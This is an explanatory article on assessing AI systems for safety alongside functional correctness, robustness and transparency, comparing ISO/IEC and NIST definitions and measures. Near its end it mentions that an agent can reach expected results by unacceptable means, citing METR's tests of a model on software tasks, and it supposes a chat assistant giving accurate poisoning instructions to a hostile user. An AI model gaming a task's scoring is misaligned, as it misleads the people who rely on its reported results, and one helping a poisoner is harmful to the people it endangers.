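# Safety as part of AI quality: assessing safety alongside functional correctness, robustness and transparency

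## What do safety, correctness, robustness and transparency mean in an assessment?

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems assess them by comparing them with stated requirements, usually to decide whether to release, use or withdraw them. Functional correctness is the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision needed. Robustness is the degree to which it maintains its level of correctness when conditions change or when inputs are unusual, invalid or hostile. Transparency is the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches the people who need it. Safety is the system's capability, under defined conditions, to avoid endangering human life, health, property or the environment. International standards bodies define all four, though they added safety to their list late and classify it at a different level from the other three.

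One example is a car that brakes by itself for pedestrians. A camera films the road, a neural network marks the people in each frame, and a control program decides whether to apply the brakes. The manufacturer designed the system for urban roads in daylight, and these conditions are its operational domain.

To assess correctness, an assessor would run the network on labelled footage from such roads, count how many pedestrians it finds and how often it marks a person where nobody is standing, and check how far off its distance estimates are. To assess robustness, she would repeat the test with rain on the lens, low sun, people under umbrellas, and perhaps a printed pattern designed to fool the network, and see how much performance drops. To assess transparency, she would check, for example, whether a driver can learn from the manual and the dashboard that the function does not work at night,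 and whether the logs contain what an accident investigator would need.

Safety is harder to assess from footage. The correctness test treats a missed pedestrian as the same error whether the car is moving at walking pace or at 50 km/h, but the miss is far more dangerous at the higher speed. A false detection does little damage on an empty street but may cause a rear-end collision on a busy one. She would also need to know what the car does when the camera fails, which a count of correct detections doesn't show.

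### Hazard, harm, risk, and the difference between a model and a system

Harm is injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that does not slow down for someone in its path. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A change that makes a car brake needlessly more often but makes fatal collisions rarer can therefore lower the total risk, even though the car makes more mistakes overall.

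The neural network in the car is a model, meaning a trained component that turns an input into an output. The system is the model plus everything that makes it do something in the world, here the camera, the control program, the brakes and the display. The same detector would have identical test scores in a car with radar as a second source and in a car without it. Correctness can therefore be a property of a model alone, but safety in the sense above can hardly be, since it depends on what happens after the output.

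A safety-critical system, such as the braking car, is one whose failure or misbehaviour can directly cause death, injury or other serious damage. A general-purpose AI model or system, such as a large language model behind a chat assistant, can do many kinds of task and was not built for one defined use. The two categories can overlap, because someone can always put a general-purpose model to a safety-critical use. The definition of safety holds "under defined conditions", which the car's manufacturer has set but which nobody sets for a general-purpose model until somebody decides what to use it for. Even then, the users may do something else with it.

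### What a quality model is

A quality model is a fixed list of characteristics and sub-characteristics that people use to specify and evaluate a product's quality. It serves as a checklist and a shared vocabulary. A buyer who has written forty requirements can compare them with the list and notice that none covers, for example, recovery after a failure. The list does not set pass marks, and the weight each characteristic deserves depends on who will use the system, for what and where.

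The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish a family of such models. The general one for software and computing products is ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 25010:2023. It has nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. A "product" here can include software, data, hardware and communication facilities, so the whole braking function counts as one.

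An annex to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), an identical national edition of the same standard, separates a product's inherent properties from its assigned ones. The price, owner and warranty are assigned properties. They can change without any change to the software, so they are not part of the quality model.

ISO and IEC also separate product quality from quality in use. Product quality concerns properties of the product itself, which an evaluator can assess by inspecting the code and design documents or by running the product and observing its behaviour. Quality in use concerns outcomes for people in a particular context, so the evaluator has to watch real or simulated use. The quality-in-use model has its own standard, ISO/IEC 25019, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), which defines the context of use as a combination of users, goals and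 tasks, resources, and environment. If any of these changes, the effects on people change too, and the evaluator has to specify the context again.

A car with automatic braking can become less safe without anyone changing it. If drivers grow used to the braking function and start to look at their phones, more people can get hurt even though every test of the car gives the same result as before.

Both the product model and the quality-in-use model cover danger to people. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019*, a reference page from a software-architecture project, lists the three quality-in-use characteristics as beneficialness, freedom from risk and acceptability. Freedom from risk has separate entries for risks to health and to human life. Safety in the product model is a capability of the product, while freedom from risk is the extent to which using the product mitigates those risks in the intended contexts.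 A high product safety rating is a reason to expect good outcomes in use, but only observing the product in use can confirm them.

### The definitions, and where each one sits

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 25059, adapts the product model to AI. Its first edition, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), adds to or amends the general list where AI systems behave differently from ordinary software. CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and ISO are processing a draft second edition, CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), in parallel.

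Functional correctness is part of functional suitability, along with completeness (whether the product covers all the specified tasks) and appropriateness (whether its functions help people accomplish them). Both editions of 25059 define it as the degree to which a product or system provides correct results with the needed precision. According to an accompanying note, AI systems, especially those that use machine learning, do not usually achieve this in all observed circumstances. A payroll program that gets one salary in fifty wrong has a bug that must be fixed, but an image classifier with the same error rate may be performing exactly as its developer promised. The assessor's job is then to measure the error rate carefully.

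Robustness is part of reliability, together with faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. It was added for AI and is not in the general model. ISO/IEC defines it as the degree to which an AI system maintains its level of functional correctness "under any circumstances". The first edition's examples of these circumstances are unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid inputs, external interference, and environmental conditions. Nobody can test every circumstance, so in practice a robustness result covers only the conditions the assessor chose.

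Transparency is the degree to which appropriate information about the AI system reaches the relevant stakeholders. It belongs to interaction capability, which the 2011 edition of the general model called usability. According to ISO/IEC, this information can include the system's functions and interfaces, the models and training data, performance benchmarks, logs, and the management practices of the organisation responsible. Transparency also matters to the results for safety, correctness and robustness, because missing processing records can make a system harder to test.

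Safety belongs to nothing else. It is one of the nine top-level characteristics, with five parts of its own, which the Bureau of Indian Standards text illustrates mostly with examples from outside AI:

- Operational constraint is the capability to keep operation within safe limits when a hazardous situation arises. One example is a constraint that keeps an aeroplane from stalling; another is a cap on the radiation from a radiology device, whatever the operator enters.
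- Risk identification is the capability to identify a course of events or operations that can expose life, property or the environment to unacceptable risk. In the braking car, this would include working out that a pedestrian's path and the car's are about to cross.
- Fail safe is the capability to go into a safe mode or return to a safe condition after a failure, like a traffic light that falls back to blinking red in all directions.
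- Hazard warning is the capability to warn operators or internal controls early enough for them to react. A pedestrian light that shows the remaining seconds does this.
- Safe integration is the capability to stay safe during and after integration with other components, for instance when the car manufacturer switches to a different camera.

A note under "fail safe" states that it is often very difficult to determine which behaviour is safer in a complex system, and recommends a hazard analysis and a safety risk assessment for such cases. For the braking car, stopping immediately after a sensor fault is a sensible fallback in a side street but a poor one in a tunnel.

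ISO and IEC also note that their definition differs from the one in other safety standards, where safety means freedom from unacceptable risk. An assessor using that other definition estimates how likely and how severe the harms are and compares the result with a threshold, while an assessor using the 25010 definition examines whether the product can avoid dangerous states. The two definitions probably differ less than the note suggests, because the text on operational constraint, risk identification and hazard warning also refers to "unacceptable risk", so someone still has to decide what is acceptable.

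Because of these positions in the hierarchy, an assessor who reports one result for each top-level characteristic will report safety separately but combine robustness with availability and recoverability in a reliability score. A service that never goes down could then get a good reliability result even if its answers get much worse on unusual inputs. Transparency would share a score with learnability and with user engagement, which covers things like harmonious colours. To report all four results side by side, the assessor has to score functional correctness, robustness and transparency separately from their parent characteristics.

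ISO/IEC defines robustness in terms of functional correctness, so robustness measures whether a system maintains its level of correctness, even if that level is low. If the pedestrian detector finds 90% of people in clear daylight and also 90% in rain, in glare and against adversarial patterns, it is as robust as the definition allows, but it misses one person in ten in each of these conditions. The definition also does not cover the consequences of errors, so the detector would be just as robust if the people it missed were all children standing close to the car. Conversely, a car whose detector fails completely in fog has poor robustness, but it may still be safe if it detects the fog and hands over to the driver in good time.

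Some characteristics in the AI quality model that bear on danger are listed outside safety. Intervenability, the degree to which an operator can intervene quickly enough to prevent harm or hazard, is under security in the draft second edition. User controllability, the degree to which a user can intervene in time, is under interaction capability, so an assessor who reads only the five parts of safety would miss both.

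### How safety entered the standards

Safety was added to the ISO/IEC 25010 product model in the 2023 edition, although it is sometimes said to have been in the 2011 edition. The foreword to the 2023 edition lists safety and its five parts among the additions since 2011, and an annex that compares the two editions line by line marks safety as new. ISO/IEC (2026) repeats the point in a draft of 25023, the companion standard on measurement. Outside the committee, arc42 had complained about the lack of safety in the 2011 model and welcomed the change. The confusion may arise because the 2011 edition held the product model and the quality-in-use model in a single document, and risk to people's health and lives is a natural topic for quality in use.

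Oddly, the quality standard for software in general now has a safety characteristic but the one written for AI does not, because of the order in which they were published. ISO and IEC published the first AI quality model in June 2023 and based it on the 2011 general model, which had no safety characteristic. In the product list, they amended functional correctness and added user controllability, functional adaptability, robustness, transparency and intervenability, but not safety. The new general model, published five months later, included safety.

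The first AI edition did state that a system's proper operation matters for the safety of its stakeholders. It also referred readers to a technical report on functional safety and AI, and explained intervenability as a way of getting from an unsafe state to a safe one. But a developer who used the list as a checklist would have found no entry for safety.

The draft second edition closes the gap by aligning the AI model with the 2023 general model, and its table of characteristics lists safety with all five parts unchanged. The draft explains what robustness, transparency and intervenability mean for an AI system, but it has no such clause for safety, which readers are to interpret as in the general standard. The examples there are about aeroplanes, radiology devices and traffic lights, so assessors have to work out how to apply "fail safe" to a chat assistant. The alignment is also incomplete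 in at least one place. For functional correctness, the draft cites the 2023 general standard but keeps the older wording about correct results and precision, whereas the 2023 wording is about accurate results "when used by intended users".

Voting on the draft second edition closed on 12 March 2026. In June 2026 its ISO catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering*, still listed it at the close-of-voting stage and said it would replace the 2023 edition. An undated reference page, arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, calls it a final draft, which would be a later stage. CEN lists the European version as unpublished, with a publication date of 18 July 2027. There is no sign that the second edition has been published, so an assessor using the published AI standard has to add safety from ISO/IEC 25010:2023 herself. The standard is a better source for the definition than a summary. The arc42 page describes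 safety as avoiding harm to "people, business, software, property or the environment", which would make a lost contract a safety matter.

### NIST's list of trustworthiness characteristics

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considers the same properties as part of risk management. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: safety; validity and reliability; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST was revising the framework in mid-2026.

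These seven characteristics also have a structure. NIST draws "valid and reliable", which includes accuracy and robustness, as the base for the others because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. It draws "accountable and transparent" as a column alongside the rest because that characteristic relates to all of them. Safety is again a separate characteristic.

| Property | Place in the draft ISO/IEC 25059 | Place in NIST's framework | How the definitions differ |
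|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Under functional suitability | Accuracy, under "valid and reliable" | NIST speaks of closeness to true or accepted values; ISO/IEC speaks of correct results with the needed precision |
| Robustness | Under reliability | Under "valid and reliable" | NIST adds that the system should minimise potential harm to people in unexpected settings |
| Transparency | Under interaction capability | Under "accountable and transparent" | NIST looks at whether information is available to people who interact with the system; ISO/IEC looks at whether it reaches relevant stakeholders |
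| Safety | Top level | A characteristic of its own | Almost none |

The two bodies define safety in nearly the same words. Both adapt or quote earlier international standards, in which a safe system is one that, under defined conditions, does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment.

NIST and ISO/IEC disagree in substance about robustness. NIST starts from a definition close to ISO/IEC's, the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, but adds that a robust system should minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. NIST therefore treats as robustness part of what ISO/IEC would treat as safety. An assessor who follows ISO/IEC would rate the fog-bound car less robust for handing over to its driver, while one who follows NIST might rate it more robust. A developer's claim that a system is robust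 means little until one knows which definition the testers used.

NIST and ISO/IEC differ less over transparency, but the braking car still illustrates the difference. NIST's wording covers people who are unaware that they are dealing with an AI system, such as a pedestrian who, in a sense, interacts with the car without knowing that it can brake automatically. ISO/IEC's wording covers the pedestrian only if the assessor counts her as a relevant stakeholder. NIST also warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, although it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is.

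## Why count safety as part of quality?

A developer could leave safety off her quality checklist, as the first AI edition of the ISO/IEC model does, and deal with danger in a separate risk-management process. The reasons for counting safety as part of quality are mostly practical, and on balance they seem good enough, because an assessor may lose far more by leaving safety off the list than the little lost by including it. But several of the usual arguments are weaker than they first appear, and one objection, about users who do harm with a product that works well, has only a partial answer.

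### Starting from properties or from harms

An assessor who takes a quality-based approach starts from the properties a product should have. She writes a requirement for each characteristic in the quality model that matters, then measures the product and checks the results against the requirements. For the braking car, one requirement might be that the detector finds a stated share of pedestrians in heavy rain.

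An assessor who takes a risk-based approach starts from what could go wrong. For a car, she might start with the risk that it doesn't slow for someone in its path, then work back to possible causes, such as a missed detection, a bug in the speed controller or a failing brake. She then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and spends most of her effort on the greatest risks.

Quality and risk evaluations also produce different kinds of results. A detection rate in rain is a property of the car wherever it is sold, but the risk is higher in a wet city full of pedestrians than in a dry one with few. *Towards AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes quality evaluation, which examines inherent properties such as robustness and security, from risk evaluation, which examines how deficiencies in those properties could lead to bad outcomes. The paper still puts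 both under one heading, "Quality/Risk", which makes sense because a risk estimate for the car needs the detection rate as an input.

An assessor who works through a list of properties can spend as much effort on an irritating fault as on a deadly one. Starting from harms instead limits the assessment to those that she or her colleagues thought of. Kästner warns in *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, that no hazard analysis technique guarantees a complete list.

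Lawyers use "risk-based" in a looser sense. Risk-based regulation targets the activities that pose the greatest risk and regulates the rest more lightly, and the EU AI Act does this with four tiers of obligations. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports a common criticism of the Act, that a system's tier depends mainly on whether its intended purpose appears on a predefined list, and much less on the measured probability and severity of harm in context. A company can therefore comply with a risk-based law without anyone having estimated a risk. The engineering tradition, which includes the general risk-management standard ISO 31000 and NIST's framework, is closer to what the assessor of the braking car does.

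The ISO/IEC committee explained the relationship between the two approaches in a separate annex, Annex B, which appears in the draft of the first AI edition, ISO/IEC (2022), and in CEN's draft of the second. The annex is informative, meaning that it adds no requirements. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 25059* (2024), a national adoption of the first edition, lists a section comparing the approaches in its contents. The annex's title is about how one approach "relates to" the other, so the committee apparently did not expect developers to pick one and drop the other.

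In practice, people use risk both to choose tests and to set quality requirements. Under *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, an ISO/IEC specification, testers use the risks of a system to choose which test techniques to apply. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) gives a made-up specification for a driving system in which a judgement about risk shapes the quality requirements. The specification first fixes the share of test data from each condition: 40% from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. It then sets separate targets for each condition. On a fine day, the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, because many pedestrians are about and they get priority. On a rainy night, when vehicles matter more, the target is 85% for each. Once these numbers are in the specification,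 testers can check them as ordinary correctness requirements.

Organisations can also join the two approaches. *Design of a Quality Management System* (2024) describes a prototype for companies that must comply with the EU AI Act, and its first component is a risk-management system. But a quality management system is a set of company processes, whereas a quality model is a list of product properties. A company can run its risk process inside its quality department and still leave safety off the list it checks the product against.

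### Is safety an implied need?

The simplest argument for counting safety as part of quality starts from the definition of quality as how well a product meets stated and implied needs. Safety is an implied need, because buyers expect a product not to harm them even when they don't specify it in the order.

The first premise takes its wording from the standards. In the version that arc42 reproduces, functional suitability is the degree to which a product provides functions that meet stated and implied needs. The premise applies this wording to the whole product instead of just its functions, which seems harmless. In guidance on EU product rules, "quality" can even mean the level of safety, along with the other public aims of the legislation.

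As it stands, the argument would also make price part of quality, because buyers have an implied need for a price they can afford. ISO and IEC leave price out of the product model because it is assigned to a product rather than inherent in it. The argument therefore needs a third premise, that safety is inherent in the product. This holds under the ISO/IEC definition of safety, but less clearly under the rival definition, freedom from unacceptable risk, because the public can become less tolerant of a risk while the product stays unchanged.

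The argument also extends beyond safety. In *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019) tried to map every item in the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group onto the ISO/IEC quality models. They found that the existing entries for freedom from risk covered economic loss, health and safety, and the environment, but not AI systems that interfere with a person's own decisions, so they proposed a new entry for risks to human autonomy. They treated fairness the same way. If harm avoidance is an implied need, these additions are hard to reject, but each one makes the list longer and harder to use.

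So the argument allows for a safety entry but doesn't show that one is necessary, because a company could meet the same need just as well through a separate risk process. The case for the entry has to depend on what happens to safety in companies that leave it out.

### Does leaving safety off the list mean that people neglect it?

Developers use a quality model to write requirements, then plan tests and budgets around them. If the model omits safety, no one in particular has to specify, measure or pay for it. By this reasoning, leaving safety out makes products less safe even when everyone involved cares about it.

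Recent standards work gives some support for counting safety as part of quality. ISO and IEC added safety to the general quality model in 2023, and the committee then drafted measures for it. The 2026 draft of the ISO/IEC measurement standard includes measures for operational constraint, risk identification, hazard warning and safe integration, in the same chapter as those for maintainability. The committee probably would not have drafted them if the model had not included safety.

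*Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), on compliance for safety-critical products, is more ambiguous evidence. It maps the Act's requirements to quality attributes, then derives technical requirements from those attributes. Safety was "notably absent" from the 2023 AI quality model, so the engineers had to add it, along with attributes for data quality, before they could apply the method. The gap made some extra work for them but did not lead them to overlook safety.

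But they were working on safety-critical products, so they were bound to look for it. Kästner observes that developers outside the traditional safety-critical fields often pay little attention to safety, and calls this a mistake. His examples of what they miss are fairly mild, such as a malfunctioning smart alarm that keeps the neighbours awake. A reminder in the standard checklist is probably most useful to these developers, because they have no hazard analysis or safety department.

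Listing a characteristic in a quality model does not guarantee that it will be measured. The 2023 model lists robustness and transparency, but *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (2026), a survey of the research literature, reports complaints that the model is too high-level, lacks metrics and thresholds, and has no specific test methods for its key characteristics. Machine learning adds another difficulty. Kuwajima and colleagues point out that developers usually get their test data by splitting off part of the data they have collected, so nobody specifies what the trained model must handle. Adding safety to the list changes little for such a team until someone decides which dangerous situations the test data must contain.

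The argument for counting safety as part of quality assumes only that properties left out of a quality model more often go unmeasured, not that listed ones always get measured. This assumption is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Comparing similar projects with and without safety in their quality models would settle the question, but none of these works includes such a comparison.

### Would separate teams miss the trade-offs?

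A change that improves one property can damage another. A team that measures only the first will report an improvement and have no reason to look further. Assessing both together should catch the damage before release.

Engineers accept the first of these claims. The 2022 draft of the AI model already noted that functional correctness, robustness and performance efficiency can trade off against one another. That sentence does not mention safety, but safety can also trade off against other qualities, such as convenience. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that the owner could silence with a wave of the hand, after finding in testing that people could also switch it off by accident. Someone who assessed the gesture for convenience alone would have rated it an improvement.

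Separate teams also have trouble understanding each other's reports. Xia and colleagues describe three communities that use the same words for different things. One works on aligning models, one on the quality of software systems, and one on risks to people and society. Machine-learning engineers use "validated" to mean that they ran a model on held-out data, while software engineers use it to mean that a system does what its users need. A safety officer who confuses the two meanings could approve a system that nobody has checked against its users' needs.

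But a shared list of properties does not ensure that anyone tests them together. If one team fills in half of the form for last month's version of the detector and another fills in the other half for this month's, the results will not show the trade-off. To find it, someone has to test all the properties on the version before the change and again on the version after it. Separate teams could do this if they agreed on versions and vocabulary. The argument therefore supports coordination, and a shared quality model is perhaps the easiest way to get it.

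### Can a system do harm just by not working?

The fourth argument is that AI systems can hurt people simply by malfunctioning. People rely on these systems for decisions that matter, and some of them do not work. This can cause harm without any malice or loss of control, so anyone assessing safety has to check whether the system works. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make this argument most fully in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They complain that scholars and policymakers often skip the question of whether a system works and go straight to ethics.

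The first example is MIDAS, an algorithm the state of Michigan used to look for unemployment-benefit fraud. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One person affected, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Harm is broader here than in the ISO/IEC definition of safety, since it includes wrongful arrests and lost benefits.

Raji and colleagues started from a repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had assembled. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was supposedly AI or data-driven and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They then sorted the cases by cause into four groups:

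- Some systems attempt an impossible task, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal.
- Engineering failures include bad design, careless implementation and missing safety features.
- Some systems fail only after deployment, when conditions change, when someone attacks them or when people use them in ways the designers had not planned for.
- Communication failures are false or inflated claims about what the product can do.

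This taxonomy by Raji and colleagues supports assessing safety together with other aspects of quality, although they did not set out to show this. They were cataloguing products that don't work, and their single table includes incorrect results, poor robustness, missing safety features and misleading information. Some of their cases also concern safety in the narrow sense. In one, someone asked Google what to do during a seizure, and the language model behind the search, which handled negation badly, returned a list of things not to do.

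This kind of harm turns up in many fields across the 283 cases, but the cases cannot be used to estimate how much of the harm from AI it accounts for, because the researchers selected cases in which the technology had failed. An error does harm when somebody relies on the output and nothing catches the mistake. MIDAS hurt people because a state acted on its output. Raji and colleagues report that after fatal crashes of Uber and Tesla self-driving cars, US investigators cited missing safeguards, such as an alert when the driver's hands leave the wheel, among the probable causes. They add that people considered the missing safeguards a more serious hazard than the cars' failure to detect a pedestrian or a truck.

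Raji and colleagues also used the argument against people who fear losing control of very capable AI. They called that fear extremely premature, because AI has to work before it can be dangerous by working too well. They were writing in 2022 about the systems of that time, so their view is not a safe guide to the systems of 2026. Their reasoning is sound but narrow. It supports checking first whether a system works, but it doesn't justify ending the assessment once it does.

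Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk can still accept the rest of the argument. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) includes product functionality issues among the risks of general-purpose AI, and its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has warned of catastrophic risks. The report also notes that evaluators struggle to say anything definite about what a general-purpose system can do, and that a fault may appear only in real use and not in tests of the model.

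### Safety belongs to the whole system

Safety engineers have long argued that software cannot be safe or unsafe by itself, because harm depends on what happens after it produces an output. On this view, safety doesn't seem to belong in a list of properties that an evaluator checks by inspecting or running a product.

Kästner explains the difference between reliability and safety with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A tank holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make it more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas in time makes the tank safe even with thinner walls. By this reasoning, a model's accuracy and robustness contribute to its reliability, as thicker walls do for the tank, and people who work only on them may overlook safeguards like the valve. Arvind Narayanan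 and Sayash Kapoor applied the point to language models in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster.

The objection that safety belongs to the system has less force against the ISO/IEC quality model, because the evaluator can treat the whole braking function, including the camera and the brakes, as the product. The quality model also lists safety separately from reliability, as Leveson's tank example suggests it should, and its "fail safe" entry covers the valve. Kästner calls safety "a relevant quality for most software systems" and evidently sees no conflict between this and his view that it belongs to the system.

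The objection does hold when the safety entry is for a component. The supplier of a pedestrian detector can report its error rates and the test conditions, but cannot honestly report that the detector is safe. Xia and colleagues make the same point about automated parking, where good object recognition does not ensure safety because the car also has to steer precisely and avoid obstacles. The safety entry for a component should probably state what the builder of the complete system has to know and do.

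General-purpose models are harder to assess for safety because a company may sell one model to thousands of businesses, each of which puts it into a different product. Any safety result for the model alone is therefore conditional on how others use it.

### Safety as one item among nine

When safety is listed beside eight other quality characteristics, a manager may trade it off against them, just as engineers routinely accept a little less speed for a little more compatibility. The ISO/IEC standard on quality requirements, ISO/IEC (2019), even has a clause on trade-offs between those requirements.

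Leaving safety out of a quality model would not stop people from trading it against other goals. A manager who cuts the time for hazard analysis to meet a launch date still trades safety for speed. Raji and colleagues describe a trade of this kind in which the harm again went beyond physical injury. In 2015 ETS, a testing company, used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English exam for a UK visa. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and the Home Office began to cancel visas. Experts' estimates of the method's error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. The people in charge had given far more weight to catching cheaters than to protecting the innocent, but nobody had to defend that choice because no document recorded it.

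A visible safety result at least lets outsiders object to it. Decision-makers also need it to apply a rule against trading safety away, such as a minimum safety score that no other score can offset.

This reply does not fully answer the objection. Developers mostly report quality as an average, such as accuracy over a test set, but Kuwajima and colleagues note that worst-case performance matters more than average performance in safety-critical systems. If the dashboard also shows safety as an average, the manager sees a number that falsely appears comparable to the other eight.

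### Who does the assessing

People responsible for product quality usually also want the product to ship, which gives them a reason to interpret doubtful results favourably. Nobody should rely on their interpretation when lives are at stake, so safety assessors should be independent of them. The objection is that safety therefore needs its own organisation and process, outside quality.

The premises are sound, but they don't fully support the conclusion. A quality model lists what to assess but doesn't specify who should assess it, so a company can use one list and still have an outside assessor evaluate safety.

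Correctness needs independent assessors too. In the ETS case, the Home Office lacked the expertise to check the voice recognition results and, at that stage, did not ask an outside expert about their quality. Hundreds of hospitals used a model by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Raji and colleagues report that outside researchers tested the model and found it poorly calibrated for other hospital settings, so a doubtful claim about correctness put patients at risk. The need for independence is a reason to separate assessors from developers for every result on which someone's safety depends, including results on correctness and robustness.

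The remaining objection concerns management. If one director controls the budget for all nine characteristics, safety work competes with the rest every quarter. Investigators of the Uber and Tesla crashes also cited an "inadequate safety culture" among the probable causes, which a checklist can't fix. A separate reporting line for safety assessors might help, and it is compatible with keeping all nine characteristics on one list.

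### People who did not buy the product, and users who misuse it

The argument from implied needs does not settle whose needs count. If only the buyer's needs count, a product can be excellent and still hurt other people. Landlords pay for automated tenant screening largely because its reports are cheap and fast. One such tool, RealPage, wrongly attributed an arrest record to Davone Jackson. He lost his chance of low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter.

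In principle, standards bodies recognise that buyers are only some of the stakeholders whose needs matter. The 2019 standard on quality requirements makes identifying stakeholders a separate step, before defining their needs. Xia and colleagues include "affected entities" among an AI system's stakeholders, meaning anyone affected by its decisions or behaviour. *prEN 18286*, a draft European standard on quality management for AI, has an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, with a section on estimating the risk and impact for affected persons.

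Whether this works depends on who draws up the list of stakeholders. The 2026 mapping study records the criticism that the quality-in-use model behind the AI standard does not take various stakeholders into account. An assessor can avoid this problem with a risk-based first step, which is to list the people the system could affect before applying the quality model. The requirements then cover the pedestrian from the start.

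Misuse is harder to treat as a failure of quality. A chat assistant that gives clear, accurate instructions to someone who wants to poison a neighbour has met that user's needs and done well on correctness and robustness, but better instructions make the outcome worse. Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk consider misuse one of the main dangers, so they have good reason to distrust any overall quality score that can be raised by helpfulness to the user.

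The ISO/IEC definitions help only a little. In the product model, safety holds under defined conditions, and a developer can define them to exclude hostile users. In the draft second edition, the entry for environmental risks covers only "the intended contexts of use". The entry for societal and ethical risks has no such limit, so an assessor could place the poisoner there, but its explanatory note lists matters such as fairness, privacy and labour practices and does not mention harmful intent. An assessor can keep safety in the quality model by adding misuse to the defined conditions, stating that the assistant must avoid endangering people even when some of its users want it to. This works if she reports safety as a separate result and does not count the poisoner's satisfaction in the product's favour.

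## How is each dimension measured?

After defining the test conditions, including hostile users, an assessor scores the system under them. She measures correctness mostly by counting errors, robustness by comparing error counts under normal and harder conditions, and transparency usually by counting what the developer has disclosed. For safety, ISO and IEC have drafted eleven measures, nine of which are simple ratios. ISO/IEC's guidance on evaluating AI quality sets no thresholds, because appropriate thresholds vary from system to system.

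### Counting errors

The simplest measure of correctness is the share of test cases the system gets right. In the draft of measurement standard 25023, an object recogniser that misclassifies 10 of 100 images scores 0.9. According to a note in the draft, values above 0.9 generally indicate high accuracy, depending on context. A score of 0.9 would be adequate for sorting holiday photos but far too low for automatic braking in a car.

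Overall accuracy is misleading when the target is rare. If one frame in a hundred contains a pedestrian, a car's detector that never marks anybody is correct on 99% of the frames. Testers therefore count missed pedestrians and false marks separately. Recall is the share of pedestrians in the footage that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its marks that are pedestrians. If the footage contains 1,000 pedestrians and the detector makes 950 marks, 900 of them correct, recall is 900/1,000, or 0.90, and precision is 900/950, or about 0.95. The car might hit the 100 pedestrians the detector missed, and the 50 false marks could make it brake unnecessarily.

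The developer can usually raise the detector's recall at the expense of its precision, or the reverse. The detector assigns a confidence to each possible pedestrian, and lowering the cut-off makes it find more people but also mistake more lamp posts for people. ISO/IEC's guidance recommends setting such cut-offs together with the business users. That seems too narrow for a car that brakes when it detects a pedestrian, because the pedestrian has more at stake than the business does.

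"Precision" has a second meaning. In the draft of 25023, it is the share of test cases whose results stay within an acceptable range of error, such as half a degree for a temperature reading. A supplier who reports a precision of 0.95 without a definition could mean either.

All of these counts require a known right answer. When nobody knows it, testers can use metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between outputs instead. For instance, a system should detect as many pedestrians in a mirrored frame as in the original. ISO/IEC's guidance also suggests expert panels for systems that replace expert judgement, and field trials where real conditions may differ from the test environment.

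Answer keys can be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as browsers and databases. One of their two benchmarks was τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests. Other researchers had already found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, and accuracy rose significantly for the agents they compared on both the full and reduced sets.

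For agents, the usual measure of correctness is the share of tasks completed, often from a single run of each task. A single run can't distinguish an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that solves every task half the time. The difference matters because a user can learn which tasks the first agent fails and avoid giving it those. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish the two with a consistency score. They run each task several times to get its success rate p, then average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The first agent has a p of 1 or 0 on every task and scores 1. The second has a p of 0.5 on every task and scores 0, although both have an accuracy of 50%. The 15 models they tested, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, all had low outcome consistency.

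### Right answers by the wrong means

An agent can also reach the expected result in an unacceptable way. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50% time horizon of ten hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about ten hours, not that the model itself works for ten hours.

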